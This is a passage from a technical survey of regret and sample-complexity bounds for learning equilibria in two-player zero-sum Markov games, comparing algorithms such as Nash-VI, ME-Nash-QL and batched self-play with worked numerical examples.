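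The variances at the separate steps add up to no more than the variance of the episode's total reward. The total lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H², and the average variance per step is at most H instead of H². Nash-VI can use this by replacing H² under the square root in β_t with an estimate of the variance at that state and joint action, calculated from the midpoint between the upper and lower values.

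The resulting theorem covers the finite game described earlier, with a fixed starting state, deterministic rewards between 0 and 1, and one procedure controlling both players. For some constant C and with probability at least 1 − p, Nash-VI outputs a pair of Markov policies with exploitability at most ε once

K ≥ C (H³SABι/ε² + H³S²ABι²/ε), where ι = log(SABT/p)

The regret bound is of order √(H²SABTι) + H³S²ABι².

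With S = 10, A = B = 4, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, and with constants and logarithms dropped, VI-ULCB's H⁴S²AB/ε² is 100 million episodes and Nash-VI's leading term H³SAB/ε² is 2 million. The ratio is HS = 50, where the factor of S comes from the extra bonus and the factor of H from the variance.

This comparison overstates Nash-VI's advantage because it leaves out the second term of its bound, H³S²AB/ε, which is also 2 million. The two terms are equal when ε = 1/S, as here. For any larger ε the second term dominates, and the bound again grows with S². The logarithms increase the second term more, since it contains ι² and the first only ι. With the logarithms included, all constants set to 1 and p = 0.01, the bounds are about 3.3 billion episodes for VI-ULCB and 2.2 billion for Nash-VI. The full factor of 50 appears only when ε is well below 1/(Sι), which is about 0.003 in this game.

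Liu and colleagues also applied the smaller bonus to learning a game before knowing its rewards. Their VI-Zero sets all rewards to zero while exploring, so the upper values measure only the remaining uncertainty. The players together choose the pair of actions with the highest upper value. VI-Zero then computes an equilibrium of the estimated game. This takes about H⁴SAB/ε² + H³S²AB/ε episodes, compared with H⁵S²AB/ε² for VI-Explore. One round of exploration can be used for N different reward functions if the number of episodes increases by a factor of log N. VI-Zero can't use the variance-based bonus, because the variance of a value depends on the rewards.

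### Burn-in

Bounds like Nash-VI's reach their stated rate only after a burn-in period of play. The burn-in ends when the first term of the regret bound, √(H²SABT), exceeds the second, H³S²AB. Ignoring logarithms, this happens once T is larger than S³ABH⁴, which in the small game is 10 million steps, or 2 million episodes. Before that point, the bound on average exploitability falls like 1/K. At 200,000 episodes, the first term contributes 0.32 to this bound and the second contributes 1.0. At 20 million episodes, they contribute 0.032 and 0.01.

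The burn-in grows with the cube of S, so it is very large in games with many states. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reduces this dependence to a single factor of S with ME-Nash-QL, an algorithm first presented at ICLR in 2024. ME-Nash-QL is a form of Nash Q-learning that stores running averages of the values, which take up much less memory than a model of the transitions. With 1,000 states and the same H, A and B, it stores on the order of 80,000 numbers, while Nash-VI stores 80 million.

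Old samples in a running average become outdated because the upper and lower values they are based on keep changing. ME-Nash-QL splits the value of the next state into a reference value and a difference. It freezes the reference for a state soon after the upper and lower values there come within 1 of each other. From then on, every sample the learner has collected helps to estimate the average of the reference, and the difference is small enough to estimate from a few recent samples. Both ME-Nash-QL and Nash-VI separate a function that no longer depends on new data from a small remainder that does.

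Li and colleagues measure data in steps. Their theorem holds for the same kind of finite game, but with arbitrary starting states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average exploitability of the policies played is at most ε once

T ≥ C₀ (H⁴SAB/ε² · log⁴(SABT/δ) + H⁷SAB/ε · log³(SAB/δ))

Dividing by H gives a leading term of H³SAB/ε² episodes, the same as Nash-VI's. ME-Nash-QL's burn-in is about SABH¹⁰ steps, compared with S³ABH⁴ for Nash-VI, so it is shorter only if S exceeds H³. With 10 states and 5 steps per episode, ME-Nash-QL's burn-in is about 1.6 billion steps, while Nash-VI's is 10 million.

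The table gives the number of episodes needed for ε = 0.1 with A = B = 4 and H = 5, again without constants and logarithmic factors. If a bound has two terms, the table includes both.

| Method | Order of the bound | S = 10 | S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-Explore | H⁵S²AB/ε² | 500 million | 5 trillion |
| VI-ULCB | H⁴S²AB/ε² | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| VI-Zero | H⁴SAB/ε² + H³S²AB/ε | 10 million + 2 million | 1 billion + 20 billion |
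| Nash-VI | H³SAB/ε² + H³S²AB/ε | 2 million + 2 million | 0.2 billion + 20 billion |
| ME-Nash-QL | H³SAB/ε² + H⁶SAB/ε | 2 million + 25 million | 0.2 billion + 2.5 billion |

For all three methods with a second term, that term is larger than the leading term at 1,000 states, so at this accuracy the leading terms are a poor guide to the full bounds. Logarithms also matter more for ME-Nash-QL than for the others, because its leading term contains the fourth power of a logarithm that is about 26 in the small game, a factor of more than 400,000. Its advantage over Nash-VI in large games therefore describes how the bounds grow with S, and does not reliably predict which algorithm learns faster in a given game.

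### Sampling a plausible game

The bound in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, where each player plays an equilibrium of a randomly drawn game, also has S outside the square root. If both players use this algorithm, the theorem states that

|E[Regret(K)]| ≤ 37HS√(ABHK log(SABHK))

where the regret is the shortfall from the equilibrium payoff. The proof assumes that nature draws the true game from a prior distribution, and that both players start from this prior. It also assumes rewards between −1 and 1, and transition probabilities that are the same at every step.

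Under this kind of sampling, known as posterior sampling, the game a player draws has the same distribution as the true game, given the data so far. The two games therefore have the same equilibrium value on average, so player 1's expected shortfall equals the expected equilibrium value of the drawn game minus the expected payoff of actual play. In the drawn game, player 1's policy earns at least the equilibrium value against any opponent. The expected shortfall is therefore at most the expected difference between what the same pair of policies earns in the drawn game and in the true game. This difference depends only on the transition and reward errors along the path of play.

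The factor S reappears because the proof sums the error in the transition probabilities over all possible next states, which introduces the same factor of √S as in VI-ULCB.

This method gives up more than a factor of S. Its guarantee is an average over the prior, so the learner could do much worse in a game that the prior makes unlikely, whereas the Nash-VI bound holds with high probability in every game. The method's guarantee also covers only payoff regret, not exploitability. A second theorem gives the same upper bound when player 2 uses any other learning algorithm, but it too measures regret against the equilibrium payoff. In the experiments, player 1's regret was highest against an opponent who knew the game and played its equilibrium.

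The usual "order of" notation omits constants and logarithms. Without them, an average shortfall of 0.1 in the small game takes H³S²AB/ε² = 20 million episodes. With them, including the explicit constant of 37, it takes about 900 billion.

### The trouble with Go

Li and colleagues give Go as an example of a game in which S exceeds H³. They put the length of a game between 150 and 722 moves, the number of actions at 360 and the number of states at 2³⁶¹, which is more than 10¹⁰⁸. Since a point on the board can be empty, black or white, 3³⁶¹ would be a more natural count, about 10¹⁷². S far exceeds H³ with either count, and ME-Nash-QL's burn-in is much shorter than Nash-VI's. But even with the smaller count, ME-Nash-QL's burn-in is more than 10¹³⁰ steps.

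The learner has never seen almost any given position in the middle of a game of Go before and will never see it again. If it kept a separate count for each position, nearly all the counts would be zero. The bound on exploitability would then be the largest possible payoff, which holds even without training.

Another reason these theorems are of little use for Go is that they measure how much play it takes to learn the transition probabilities, which the rules of Go already determine exactly. The hard part is the backward calculation over all the positions, which the theorems assume the learner can do. Programs that play Go well avoid this calculation by using neural networks that apply what they learn in one position to similar ones. A useful bound for these programs would have to replace S with a measure of how far experience in one position helps in another.

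### Features in place of states

The simplest such measure is the number of features. Suppose the value of every state and joint action is a weighted sum of d known quantities, such as material advantage in chess, with unknown weights. If d = 2, accurate values at two positions with sufficiently different features determine both weights. The learner can then calculate the value everywhere else without visiting every state.

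Xie and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. They prove that one player's shortfall from the equilibrium payoff is at most of order √(d³H³T), whatever the opponent does, and this bound does not contain the number of states. An unstructured finite game also fits the assumption if each combination of state and joint action has its own feature, which makes d equal to SAB. In that case, Liu and colleagues list the self-play version of the method as needing H⁴S³A³B³/ε² episodes, far more than VI-ULCB needs, so the method's advantage comes entirely from knowing good features.

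### Learning with an exploiter

In *The Power of Exploiter*, Jin, Liu and Yu (2021) allow the learner to use any class F of candidate value functions, including nonlinear ones. They point out that choosing a jointly greedy pair of policies, as VI-ULCB and Nash-VI do, no longer works in general, because the class must be able to represent the result of applying the Bellman equation to value estimates inflated by bonuses. Tables and some linear models can do this, but many function classes used in practice cannot.

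Their algorithm trains one player at a time, with a second player, the exploiter, looking for that player's weaknesses. Each episode has the following steps:

1. The learner keeps every candidate function that fits the data about as well as the best available one.
2. The main player picks the remaining candidate with the highest equilibrium value at the start of the game, and plays the equilibrium policy that goes with it.
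3. The exploiter repeats the fitting for a different target, the value of a best response to the main player's policy. It picks the candidate most favourable to itself and plays the corresponding best response.
4. The two policies play an episode, which goes into the data.

Because the exploiter takes part in training, the data include states that a best responder would reach. The gap between the main player's optimistic value and the exploiter's estimate bounds the main player's shortfall, and training stops when this gap is small enough.

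The Bellman-Eluder dimension of the class replaces S. Each candidate function and policy together define an error function, which measures how far the candidate violates the Bellman equation for a best response to that policy. The dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each new situation has some error function that is large there but was close to zero on average in all the earlier ones. In a finite game without structure, a large new error essentially requires an untried combination of state and joint action, so the dimension is at most about SAB, up to a logarithm. With d linear features it is about d. In a game where each of many observations corresponds to one of m underlying states, a variant of the dimension is about m, even if the learner does not know which observations belong together.

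The theorem has two assumptions. Realizability requires F to contain the equilibrium value function and the best-response value function against every policy that a member of F induces. Completeness requires a second class G, also given to the learner, to contain the result of applying the Bellman equation to any function in F. The total reward per episode is at most 1. With high probability, the algorithm then finds a policy for the main player that is within order ε of optimal after about

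K = H² d_BE log(|F||G|)/ε²

episodes, up to further logarithms, where d_BE is the Bellman-Eluder dimension. For d linear features, both the dimension and the logarithm are about d, and the result is H²d²/ε², compared with the cube of d in the result of Xie and colleagues. A second run trains the other player, and the two shortfalls add up to the exploitability of the pair.

This generality makes the bound larger in cases that don't need it. If we treat the small game as a linear one with d = SAB = 160 and rescale the rewards to match, the bound is H⁴S²A²B²/ε², or 1.6 billion episodes per player, compared with 2 million for Nash-VI's leading term. Jin, Liu and Yu also note that there is no known efficient way to carry out the optimizations in steps 2 and 3.

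The assumptions are also hard to check for a neural network. If they hold only approximately, with errors ε_real and ε_comp, the bound on the policy's shortfall grows by about H√d_BE (ε_real + ε_comp). With H = 5 and d_BE = 100, a combined error of 0.01 adds 0.5 to the bound, which is half of the largest possible reward. Further play does not reduce this added term.

### Counting the parameters of a model

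One can also assume structure in the transition probabilities. In a linear mixture model, the true transition probabilities are a weighted average of d known transition models, and the learner has to find the weights for each step. *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games* (2021) gives a regret bound of order √(d²H² + dH³)·√T + d²H³ + d³H². The last two terms do not grow with T, so this bound also has a burn-in, with d in place of S. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) has an explicit burn-in term in one of its bounds for linear models. The term is proportional to H times the number of episodes needed before the confidence margins become reliable, since the loss in each of those episodes can be as large as H.

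*Incentivize without Bonus* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar rate without calculating confidence margins. Its method, VMG, computes an equilibrium of the currently estimated game, then fits the transition model to the data again, this time also favoring models in which the players could gain a lot by deviating from that equilibrium. Each player's best response in the new model shows where such a gain might lie. VMG plays the equilibrium pair once and each best response once against the other player's equilibrium policy, so a round in a two-player game takes three episodes. If the suspected gain is not real, the new data will show it.

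The theorem assumes that the true transition probabilities belong to a linear mixture model with known components. The regret is the sum over T rounds of the players' average gain, which is half the exploitability in a zero-sum game. It is at most of order d√(H³T), up to logarithms, which gives a bound of about d²H³/ε² episodes for two players. The logarithmic factor depends on the number of states S only through √(log S). For Go with 2³⁶¹ states, log S is about 250 and its square root is about 16.

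However, the theorem bounds only the number of episodes, not the computation. The rules of Go are known, so a single transition model with a weight of 1 describes the game exactly, and d = 1. The bound is then modest, but VMG starts every round by computing an equilibrium of the estimated game, which means solving Go when the estimate has the correct rules.

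## What skipping policy updates does to the bound

Before every episode, VI-ULCB and Nash-VI solve one matrix game for each state and step, or 50 in the game with 10 states and 5 steps. Frequent updates are also harder when many machines play at once, because the machines have to pool their data before each update. Qiao and Wang (2024), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints*, give the example of self-driving cars, where a new policy takes weeks to reach the vehicles while millions of them collect data every second.

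A learner can save updates by freezing both policies for a block of episodes. Exploitability depends only on the policies, so every episode in a block adds the same amount to the regret. If block m lasts L_m episodes and the players use (μ^m, ν^m) throughout,

Regret(K) = Σ_m L_m · Expl(μ^m, ν^m)

The players still collect data during the block, but the data cannot lower exploitability until the next update. Long blocks therefore increase the bound noticeably unless the policies are already good.

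Updating the policies only after episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on takes just 20 updates in a million episodes, but it can greatly increase the regret. The increase would be only about a fifth if exploitability always fell like 1/√n with the number n of episodes seen. However, VI-ULCB's bound holds for the average over episodes, and some of its policies are exploitable because they explore. In the earlier game with the rows Top and Bottom and the columns Left and Right, for example, VI-ULCB played the untried pair Bottom and Right, whose exploitability was 0.5. After one visit, the players know that the reward there is 1, which makes Bottom and Left an equilibrium. Players who kept playing Bottom and Right for half a million episodes would add 250,000 to the regret and learn nothing after the first episode.

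### Updating when a visit count doubles

The remedy is to time updates by visit counts. After each episode, the learner compares the count for every combination of step, state and joint action with its value at the last update. It computes new policies only if some count has at least doubled or risen from zero. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer used this rule for a single agent in 2010. According to *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021), their work inspired UCSG, a 2017 method for zero-sum games.

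The rule changes the regret bound very little. Let n be the count of a combination at the last update and N its current count. As long as the learner has not updated, N is less than 2n, so the stale count n is more than half the current one. The bracket around the best responses was correct when the learner computed the policies, and it stays correct while they are frozen. The exploitability in each episode is therefore at most the expected sum of 4β_n along the path of play, and

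β_n = c√(H²Sι/n) ≤ √2 · c√(H²Sι/N) = √2 · β_N

Every bonus is at most √2 times as large as it would be with fresh counts, so the leading term of the regret bound grows by at most the same factor.

The loss is smaller still when the bonuses are added up. Suppose a combination triggers updates at 1, 2, 4, 8 visits and so on. Between n and 2n visits, its stale bonuses add up to n · 1/√n = √n. Over N visits, the total is at most 2.42√N, compared with 2√N under continuous updating. The bound therefore grows by about 21%, and about 46% more episodes offset this increase. For Nash-VI, the part of the bonus that falls like 1/t can at most double, which lengthens the burn-in.

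It remains to count the updates. A combination triggers one at its first visit, and its count must then at least double before it triggers another. Since no count can exceed K, each combination triggers at most log₂K + 1 updates, and all of them together trigger at most

SABH(log₂K + 1)

With S = 10, A = B = 4, H = 5 and K = one million, this is 800 × 20.9, or about 17,000 updates, an average of one per 60 episodes. The learner solves about 850,000 matrix games instead of 50 million. Playing a thousand times as many episodes would raise the number of updates only to about 25,000.

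Even 17,000 is an overestimate, because the formula allows every combination to receive a million visits, while the counts at each step add up to a million in total. The number of triggers is largest when play is spread evenly. Each combination then has 6,250 visits and triggers at most 13.6 updates, for a total of about 11,000.

*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports the same count for a single agent, about SAH log₂K policy changes, with regret still of order √(SAH³K).

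Visit counts help little when the learner generalizes across states, since it may never see the same state twice. *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints* (Xiong, Wang and Yang, 2023) replaces them with a test of how well the current estimate fits the data. The learner keeps every candidate function whose error is within a certain margin of the lowest error, and it plays the policy of the most optimistic candidate. It switches policies only when that candidate's error exceeds the lowest error by five times the margin.

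A new candidate starts within one margin, so the learner drops it only after it accumulates an error of at least about two margins on new episodes. The assumption on the function class limits these errors to a total of about d log K margins per step over K episodes, where d measures the complexity of the class. The learner therefore changes policies at most about dH log K times, and its regret is of order H√(dK). Like the doubling rule, this rule lets the learner wait to change policies until the new data contain about as much information as the old.

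### Fixing the blocks in advance

Under the doubling rule, the learner has to check the counts after every episode. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to divide a long block among many machines, because the block's length isn't known in advance. They therefore require the learner to choose the number and lengths of the blocks before the first episode. The number of blocks, called the algorithm's batch complexity, also limits the number of policy changes, since every change starts a new block.

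Earlier work on single agents instead counted switches between policies and allowed only deterministic ones. This measure doesn't suit games with simultaneous moves. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of ±1, a best responder beats every deterministic policy, so after K episodes the player's total shortfall from the value of the game is K, however often the player switches. The policy that plays each action a third of the time has no shortfall and never needs to change. Qiao and Wang acknowledge that one could count switches between randomized policies, but a schedule of updates fixed in advance is a stricter requirement.

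### Discarding policies in a few blocks

Qiao and Wang's algorithm needs only about H + log log K blocks. It starts with the set of all Markov policies for the max-player and discards those that cannot be optimal. The algorithm divides the K episodes into stages. The first two stages have three parts, and the later ones skip the first part:

1. **Crude exploration.** For each step h in turn, the learner finds policy pairs that reach each state and joint action as often as possible, and plays a random mixture of them for one block. It then estimates the transition probabilities at that step. It sets aside the transitions that occurred fewer than about H²ι times, because no remaining policy can reach them often enough for them to matter much.
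2. **Fine exploration.** Using the crude estimates, the learner computes one mixture of policy pairs that covers everything a remaining pair might do. It plays this mixture for one block and a mixture from the crude exploration for another, and estimates the game again.
3. **Elimination.** The learner calculates the worst-case value of each remaining max-player policy in the estimated game, and discards the policies that are clearly worse than the best one.

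The threshold H²ι makes each estimated transition probability accurate to within a factor of about 1 ± 1/H. Over H steps these factors compound to a constant, so the crude estimates are good enough to plan the fine exploration.

The mixture in the fine exploration replaces the optimism in VI-ULCB. At each step, a remaining policy pair has some probability of reaching a given state and joint action, which can be divided by the mixture's probability of reaching them. Qiao and Wang prove that some mixture keeps the sum of these ratios over all states, joint actions and steps at or below HSAB for every remaining pair. A stage of T episodes then estimates the value of every remaining pair to within about ε = √(H³S²AB/T), ignoring logarithms and a smaller term for the neglected transitions.

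An equilibrium policy's estimated value is at most 2ε below the best estimate, because each of the two estimates can be off by ε. The learner discards only policies whose estimates are more than 2ε below the best, so it keeps the equilibrium policy. Any other policy it keeps is at most 4ε worse than an equilibrium policy.

Now the accounting by blocks applies. Stage k has T_k episodes, and the max-player's policies in it have survived a stage of T_{k−1} episodes. The regret of stage k is therefore at most about

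T_k · √(H³S²AB/T_{k−1})

Qiao and Wang set T_k = K^{1−1/2^k}, which makes T_k/√T_{k−1} equal to √K at every stage. For K = one million, leaving out the extra exploration episodes, the schedule is:

| Stage k | Episodes T_k | T_k/√T_{k−1} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | |
| 2 | about 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 177,800 | 1,000 |
| 4 | about 421,700 | 1,000 |
| 5 | the remaining 367,900 | about 570 |

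The first stage has no earlier data, so its regret can be as high as H per episode, or 1,000H in total. Each later stage adds at most √K times √(H³S²AB). There are at most log₂log₂K + 2 stages, a number that hardly grows with K, so the total regret is of order √(H³S²ABK) = √(H²S²ABT), up to logarithms.

With n stages there are 2H + 2n blocks. For n = 5 and H = 5, that is 20 blocks, compared with up to 17,000 updates under the doubling rule.

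This saving comes with restrictions that don't appear in the order of the bound. The regret here is the max-player's shortfall from the value of the game, which is only one of the two parts of the exploitability. The learner keeps every min-player policy for exploration, and these policies can remain as exploitable as the game allows. The learner can also find a good min-player policy by running the algorithm again with the roles reversed, but the summed exploitability of the policy pairs it plays along the way still has no useful bound.

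The proof also requires a very long burn-in, with K at least of order H¹⁴S⁸A⁶B⁶. In the small game this is about 10²⁵ episodes, so the million episodes in the table illustrate the schedule but are far too few for the guarantee. The burn-in is this long because the learner stops looking for the neglected transitions after the second stage, and the resulting error can add as much as H⁵S³A²B²K^{1/4} to the regret. This term grows slowly with K, but its coefficient is very large.

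Computation is a further obstacle, because the learner has to compare all the remaining policies, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states and steps. Qiao and Wang give an efficient version only for games with one state and one step, where log log K blocks are enough for a regret of order √(ABK). For a single agent, Zhang and colleagues have an efficient algorithm with about H + log log K blocks, and the leading term of its regret, √(SAH³K), avoids the extra factor of √S in the bound for games. Qiao and Wang believe that their analysis is tight and that removing this factor would take a new algorithm.

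If only the final policies matter, the learner can explore without looking at the rewards, as VI-Explore does. Qiao and Wang's version uses H + 2 blocks and then computes an equilibrium of the estimated game, which provides policies for both players at once. It needs about

H³S²AB/ε² + H⁵S³A²B²/ε

episodes. With ε = 0.1 in the small game, the two terms are 20 million and 8 billion. VI-Zero, which updates its policies after every episode, needs 12 million by the same way of counting. The extra data are the price of having only seven blocks, at least according to the bounds.

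### How few blocks are enough

Qiao and Wang also prove that any algorithm with regret of order √K, times a polynomial in S, A, B and H, needs at least on the order of

H/log_A K + log log K

blocks. They take the result from Zhang and colleagues, who proved it for a single agent. It carries over because a game in which the min-player has only one action is a single-agent problem.

The log log K part holds even for a game with one state and one step. With a single block, the learner never updates its policy, and the regret grows like K. With two blocks, a first block of length L adds about L to the regret, and the second adds about K/√L. The sum is smallest when L is about K^{2/3}, and the regret is then about K^{2/3}, or 10,000 for a million episodes. Choosing the lengths of three, four and five blocks in the same way gives about 2,700, 1,600 and 1,250, compared with √K = 1,000. About log₂log₂K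 blocks bring the regret within a constant factor of √K.

The part with H comes from a game that works like a combination lock. At each step, only one of the A actions keeps the player on track, and any other throws the player off for the rest of the episode. The player is rewarded only for completing the lock. A learner that does not know the combination must choose its policy for a whole block of episodes before seeing any results. For any policy, some combination makes the chance of staying on track fall by at least a factor of A per step. After about 2log_A K steps the chance is at most 1/K², so even K episodes are unlikely to get past that point. A block reveals only about 2log_A K further steps of the combination, however long it lasts.

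In Zhang and colleagues' construction, the lock takes up half of the episode and the reward comes in the other half, so a learner that never opens the lock loses about H/2 in every episode. With A = 4 and a million episodes, each block reveals at most about 21 steps, so a game with H = 1,000 needs at least 22 blocks. Qiao and Wang's algorithm would use about 2,010. The formulas for the two counts match up to a logarithm, but here the counts differ by a factor of about 90.

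For H = 5, the lock gives no useful lower bound. There are only 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so a player acting at random would open the lock about a thousand times in a million episodes.

### Freezing one player at a time

In the settings discussed so far, both players can change policy only at the same updates. Xiong and colleagues restrict only the max-player, who must wait until the end of each of M blocks to change policy, while the min-player may change after every episode. Qiao and Wang describe their work, which appeared a year later, as the first on games with few policy updates.

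Xiong and colleagues divide the K episodes into M blocks of equal length. The regret, here the max-player's shortfall from the optimal value, is of order √(dK) + dK/M, up to logarithms and factors of H. The proof shows that the frozen policy can fit the new data badly in only about d log²K blocks, and each of these adds at most its length, K/M, to the regret. To keep the dK/M term below √(dK), the max-player needs about √(dK) blocks, which is 10,000 for d = 100 and a million episodes. Equal blocks are a poor choice when there are few of them. With 20 blocks, the first takes 50,000 episodes, whereas Qiao and Wang's first stage takes 1,000.

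For a single agent, Xiong and colleagues can reduce the number of blocks to the order of dH times a power of log K. They inspect the data only when the current block reaches 1, 2, 4, 8, … episodes, and change the policy if the fit has become too poor. Their result does not cover zero-sum games. With a fixed policy, errors build up at a steady rate, so they cannot grow much between inspections. A min-player who changes policy within the block can cause a sudden increase that the max-player discovers too late. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the learner does not control the opponent and stale estimates lead to payoff regret of order K^{2/3}.

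The choice of update also matters. A natural way to train two players is to freeze one, let the other learn a best response, and then swap. In matching pennies, this procedure cycles. If both begin with heads, the column player, who wants the coins to differ, switches to tails. The row player then switches to tails, the column player to heads, and the row player to heads, returning them to the start. Every pair of policies in this cycle is deterministic, so exploitability stays at its maximum of 2.

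The result is different if one player moves slowly. Suppose the row player begins with 80% heads and moves by one percentage point per round towards the better action, while the column player always plays an exact best response. The column player shows tails as long as the row player prefers heads, so the row player drifts down to the equilibrium of 50% in 30 rounds and then stays within a point of it. The row player's policy then contributes at most 0.02 to exploitability, but the column player's policy is still deterministic and contributes 1.

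Slowing both players equally is not enough either. Let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, where p and q are the probabilities of heads. The payoff is then xy. If both players take a small step η in the direction that improves their own payoff, x becomes x + ηy and y becomes y − ηx. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², is then multiplied by 1 + η², so the players spiral outwards. Adding a pull of strength τ towards even mixing changes the steps to x + η(y − τx) and y − η(x + τy), and the factor becomes

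(1 − ητ)² + η²

This is below 1 when η is small enough compared with τ. For η = τ = 0.1, it is 0.9901, and a thousand rounds reduce the distance to less than 1% of its initial value.

In matching pennies, the pull toward an even mix leads to the equilibrium because the equilibrium is an even mix. In other games, the pull makes the policies settle away from equilibrium, so the learner has to weaken it over time. In a game with several states, the payoffs of each matrix game also depend on value estimates that change during learning.

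Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, compares finite-sample results for players who learn separately, each seeing the states and its own actions and rewards but not the other's actions. The game continues indefinitely and discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step. Wei and colleagues (2021) and Chen and colleagues (2024) give guarantees for the final policies of batched or nested procedures. Cai and colleagues (2023) slow down the value updates to get guarantees for the policies used in every round. Zhang's method, ARTD, improves on their rate, and its exploitability falls like t^{−1/4} after t rounds.

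ARTD has three learning rates. The highest is for a running average of the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The policy learning rate is cθ times that rate, where c is a small constant and θ is the current strength of the regularization, which pulls the policies away from being deterministic. The learning rate for the value estimates that define the matrix games is cθ times the policy rate. For θ = 0.01, each rate is at most a hundredth of the one before it.

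The reason for this ordering is that the exploitability of the current policies is at most

2/(1−γ)² · (Δ + δ)

where Δ is the largest exploitability in any of the matrix games that the value estimates define, and δ measures how far these estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation for the equilibrium. The policies can reduce Δ only if the matrix games hold still long enough to learn them, but the values have to move to reduce δ. ARTD therefore weakens the regularization more slowly when the value estimates lag behind the running averages. The factor in front is large. With γ = 0.9 it is 200, so the errors in both parts have to be very small before the bound becomes useful.

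Alternating best responses do work in potential games, where a single function rises whenever any player improves its own payoff, so the players cannot return to an earlier pair of policies. Skipping communication is also much easier in these games. In *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints* (Xiong and Singh, 2026), players use an old gradient, an estimate of which way to change each policy, to predict several future policies at once, and they collect data for all of them before communicating again. For potential games, the number of communication rounds grows only like ε^{−3/4}, where ε is the largest gain any player can make by deviating. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.01 requires about 32 rounds.

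### Updating only the states that players visit

An algorithm can also skip updates in parts of the game. The optimistic Nash Q-learning algorithm of Bai and colleagues updates its estimates and policies only in the states it visits. In the small game, an episode visits 5 of the 50 combinations of state and step, so the policies in the other 45 don't change.

Skipping policy updates saves most of the computation, but the gap between the upper and lower values no longer bounds exploitability as it does in VI-ULCB. With local updates, the policy in a state may have been computed when the opponent played differently in later states. A best response that passes through this state faces the opponent's current policy in the later states, so its value may be higher than the old upper value. The upper and lower values still bracket V^⋆, the value of the game.

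Zehfroosh and Tanner (2020), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games*, use a stricter form of delay. Their Delayed Nash Q-learning changes the value of a state and joint action only after m new visits, and it averages the m results to reduce noise. All estimates start at 1/(1−γ), the largest possible value, and an update goes through only if it changes the estimate by enough, as set by a threshold ε₁. If each change lowers an estimate by at least ε₁, there can be at most SAB/((1−γ)ε₁) changes for each player, no matter how long play lasts. With 10 states, four actions per player, γ = 0.9 and ε₁ = 0.01, the limit is 160,000. The doubling rule allows more updates as play continues but keeps improving the estimates, whereas Delayed Nash Q-learning stops at a fixed accuracy.

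The theorem covers general-sum games, but it requires a strong assumption about every matrix game that arises during learning. Each of these games must have either an equilibrium that gives both players their highest possible payoffs or one in which neither player's payoff falls when the other deviates. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum matrix game has the second property. But both players' estimates start too high, so the matrix games during learning may not be zero-sum even if the underlying game is.

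The guarantee also does little to bound exploitability. Zehfroosh and Tanner show that, in all but a limited number of steps, each player's expected payoff is at least its equilibrium payoff minus a small error. Policies far from equilibrium can meet this standard, as the earlier matching pennies examples show.

ARTD's updates are partly local and partly global. After each move, it changes the policies only in the state the players just visited. It holds all the value estimates fixed until every state has supplied at least one observation, then revises them together. Without Zhang's rule, the values of the states that follow a rarely visited state could change hundreds of times between two visits to it, and each time its policies would have to learn a different matrix game from a single observation. With the rule, the policies in every state receive at least one update before the matrix games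 change. Each value estimate also moves by no more than a small fixed amount at a time, even if the running average is much further away.

The drawback is that the least visited state determines how often the value estimates for all states are revised. If all states are equally likely at every step, it takes about 29 steps on average to see all 10 states of a small game, and about 7,500 to see all 1,000 states of a larger one. If a state comes up only once in 100,000 steps, each revision of the value estimates takes about that long. Zhang's bound accounts for this through L, the most steps it takes on average to get from any state to any other, whatever policies the players use. The bound on exploitability grows like L^{1/4}, so the number of steps needed to guarantee a given exploitability grows in proportion to L.

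The theorem assumes that L is finite, a kind of assumption that Bai and Jin dropped in 2020. This rules out the combination lock, where a wrong action makes the rest of the lock unreachable. VI-ULCB can leave a rarely reached state almost unexplored, but ARTD must wait for visits to it before every revision, even if neither player would gain by going there.

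## Which of the learned policies is close to equilibrium

A learner that plays K episodes produces K pairs of policies, and a regret bound limits only the sum of their exploitabilities. Using the result requires a single pair or a way to combine the K pairs.

The simplest conversion divides the regret by K, so if the regret is at most Kε, the average exploitability is at most ε. Bai and Jin draw one of the K episodes at random and keep its policies, whose expected exploitability equals this average. With VI-ULCB, about H⁴S²AB/ε² episodes are enough for an expected exploitability of ε. The policies drawn can still be more exploitable than average. Exploitability is never negative, so fewer than a third of the episodes can exceed three times the average, but we can't tell from the regret bound which ones do.

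Nash-VI doesn't have to gamble, because the gap between its upper and lower values at the start of the game is at least as large as the exploitability of the current policies. The algorithm keeps the pair from the episode with the smallest gap so far. Liu and colleagues obtain their theorem about the final policies from the chain

Expl(μ^out,ν^out) ≤ min_k [V_1^up − V_1^low] ≤ (1/K) Σ_k [V_1^up − V_1^low] ≤ ε

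The values inside the brackets are those of episode k at s_1. The learner can compute the gap itself and needs to store only one pair of policies at a time. In an easy game, the gap may fall below ε long before the theorem guarantees it will, and the learner can stop then.

### Mixing whole policies

A mixture policy uses all K policies. At the start of every episode, the max-player secretly draws a number k between 1 and K and follows μ^k to the end. The min-player makes its own independent draw. Call the two mixtures μ̂ and ν̂. Against any opponent ν, the max-player's mixture earns the average of what its parts earn, so its worst-case value is

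V^{μ̂,†} = min_ν (1/K) Σ_k V^{μ^k,ν} ≥ (1/K) Σ_k min_ν V^{μ^k,ν} = (1/K) Σ_k V^{μ^k,†}

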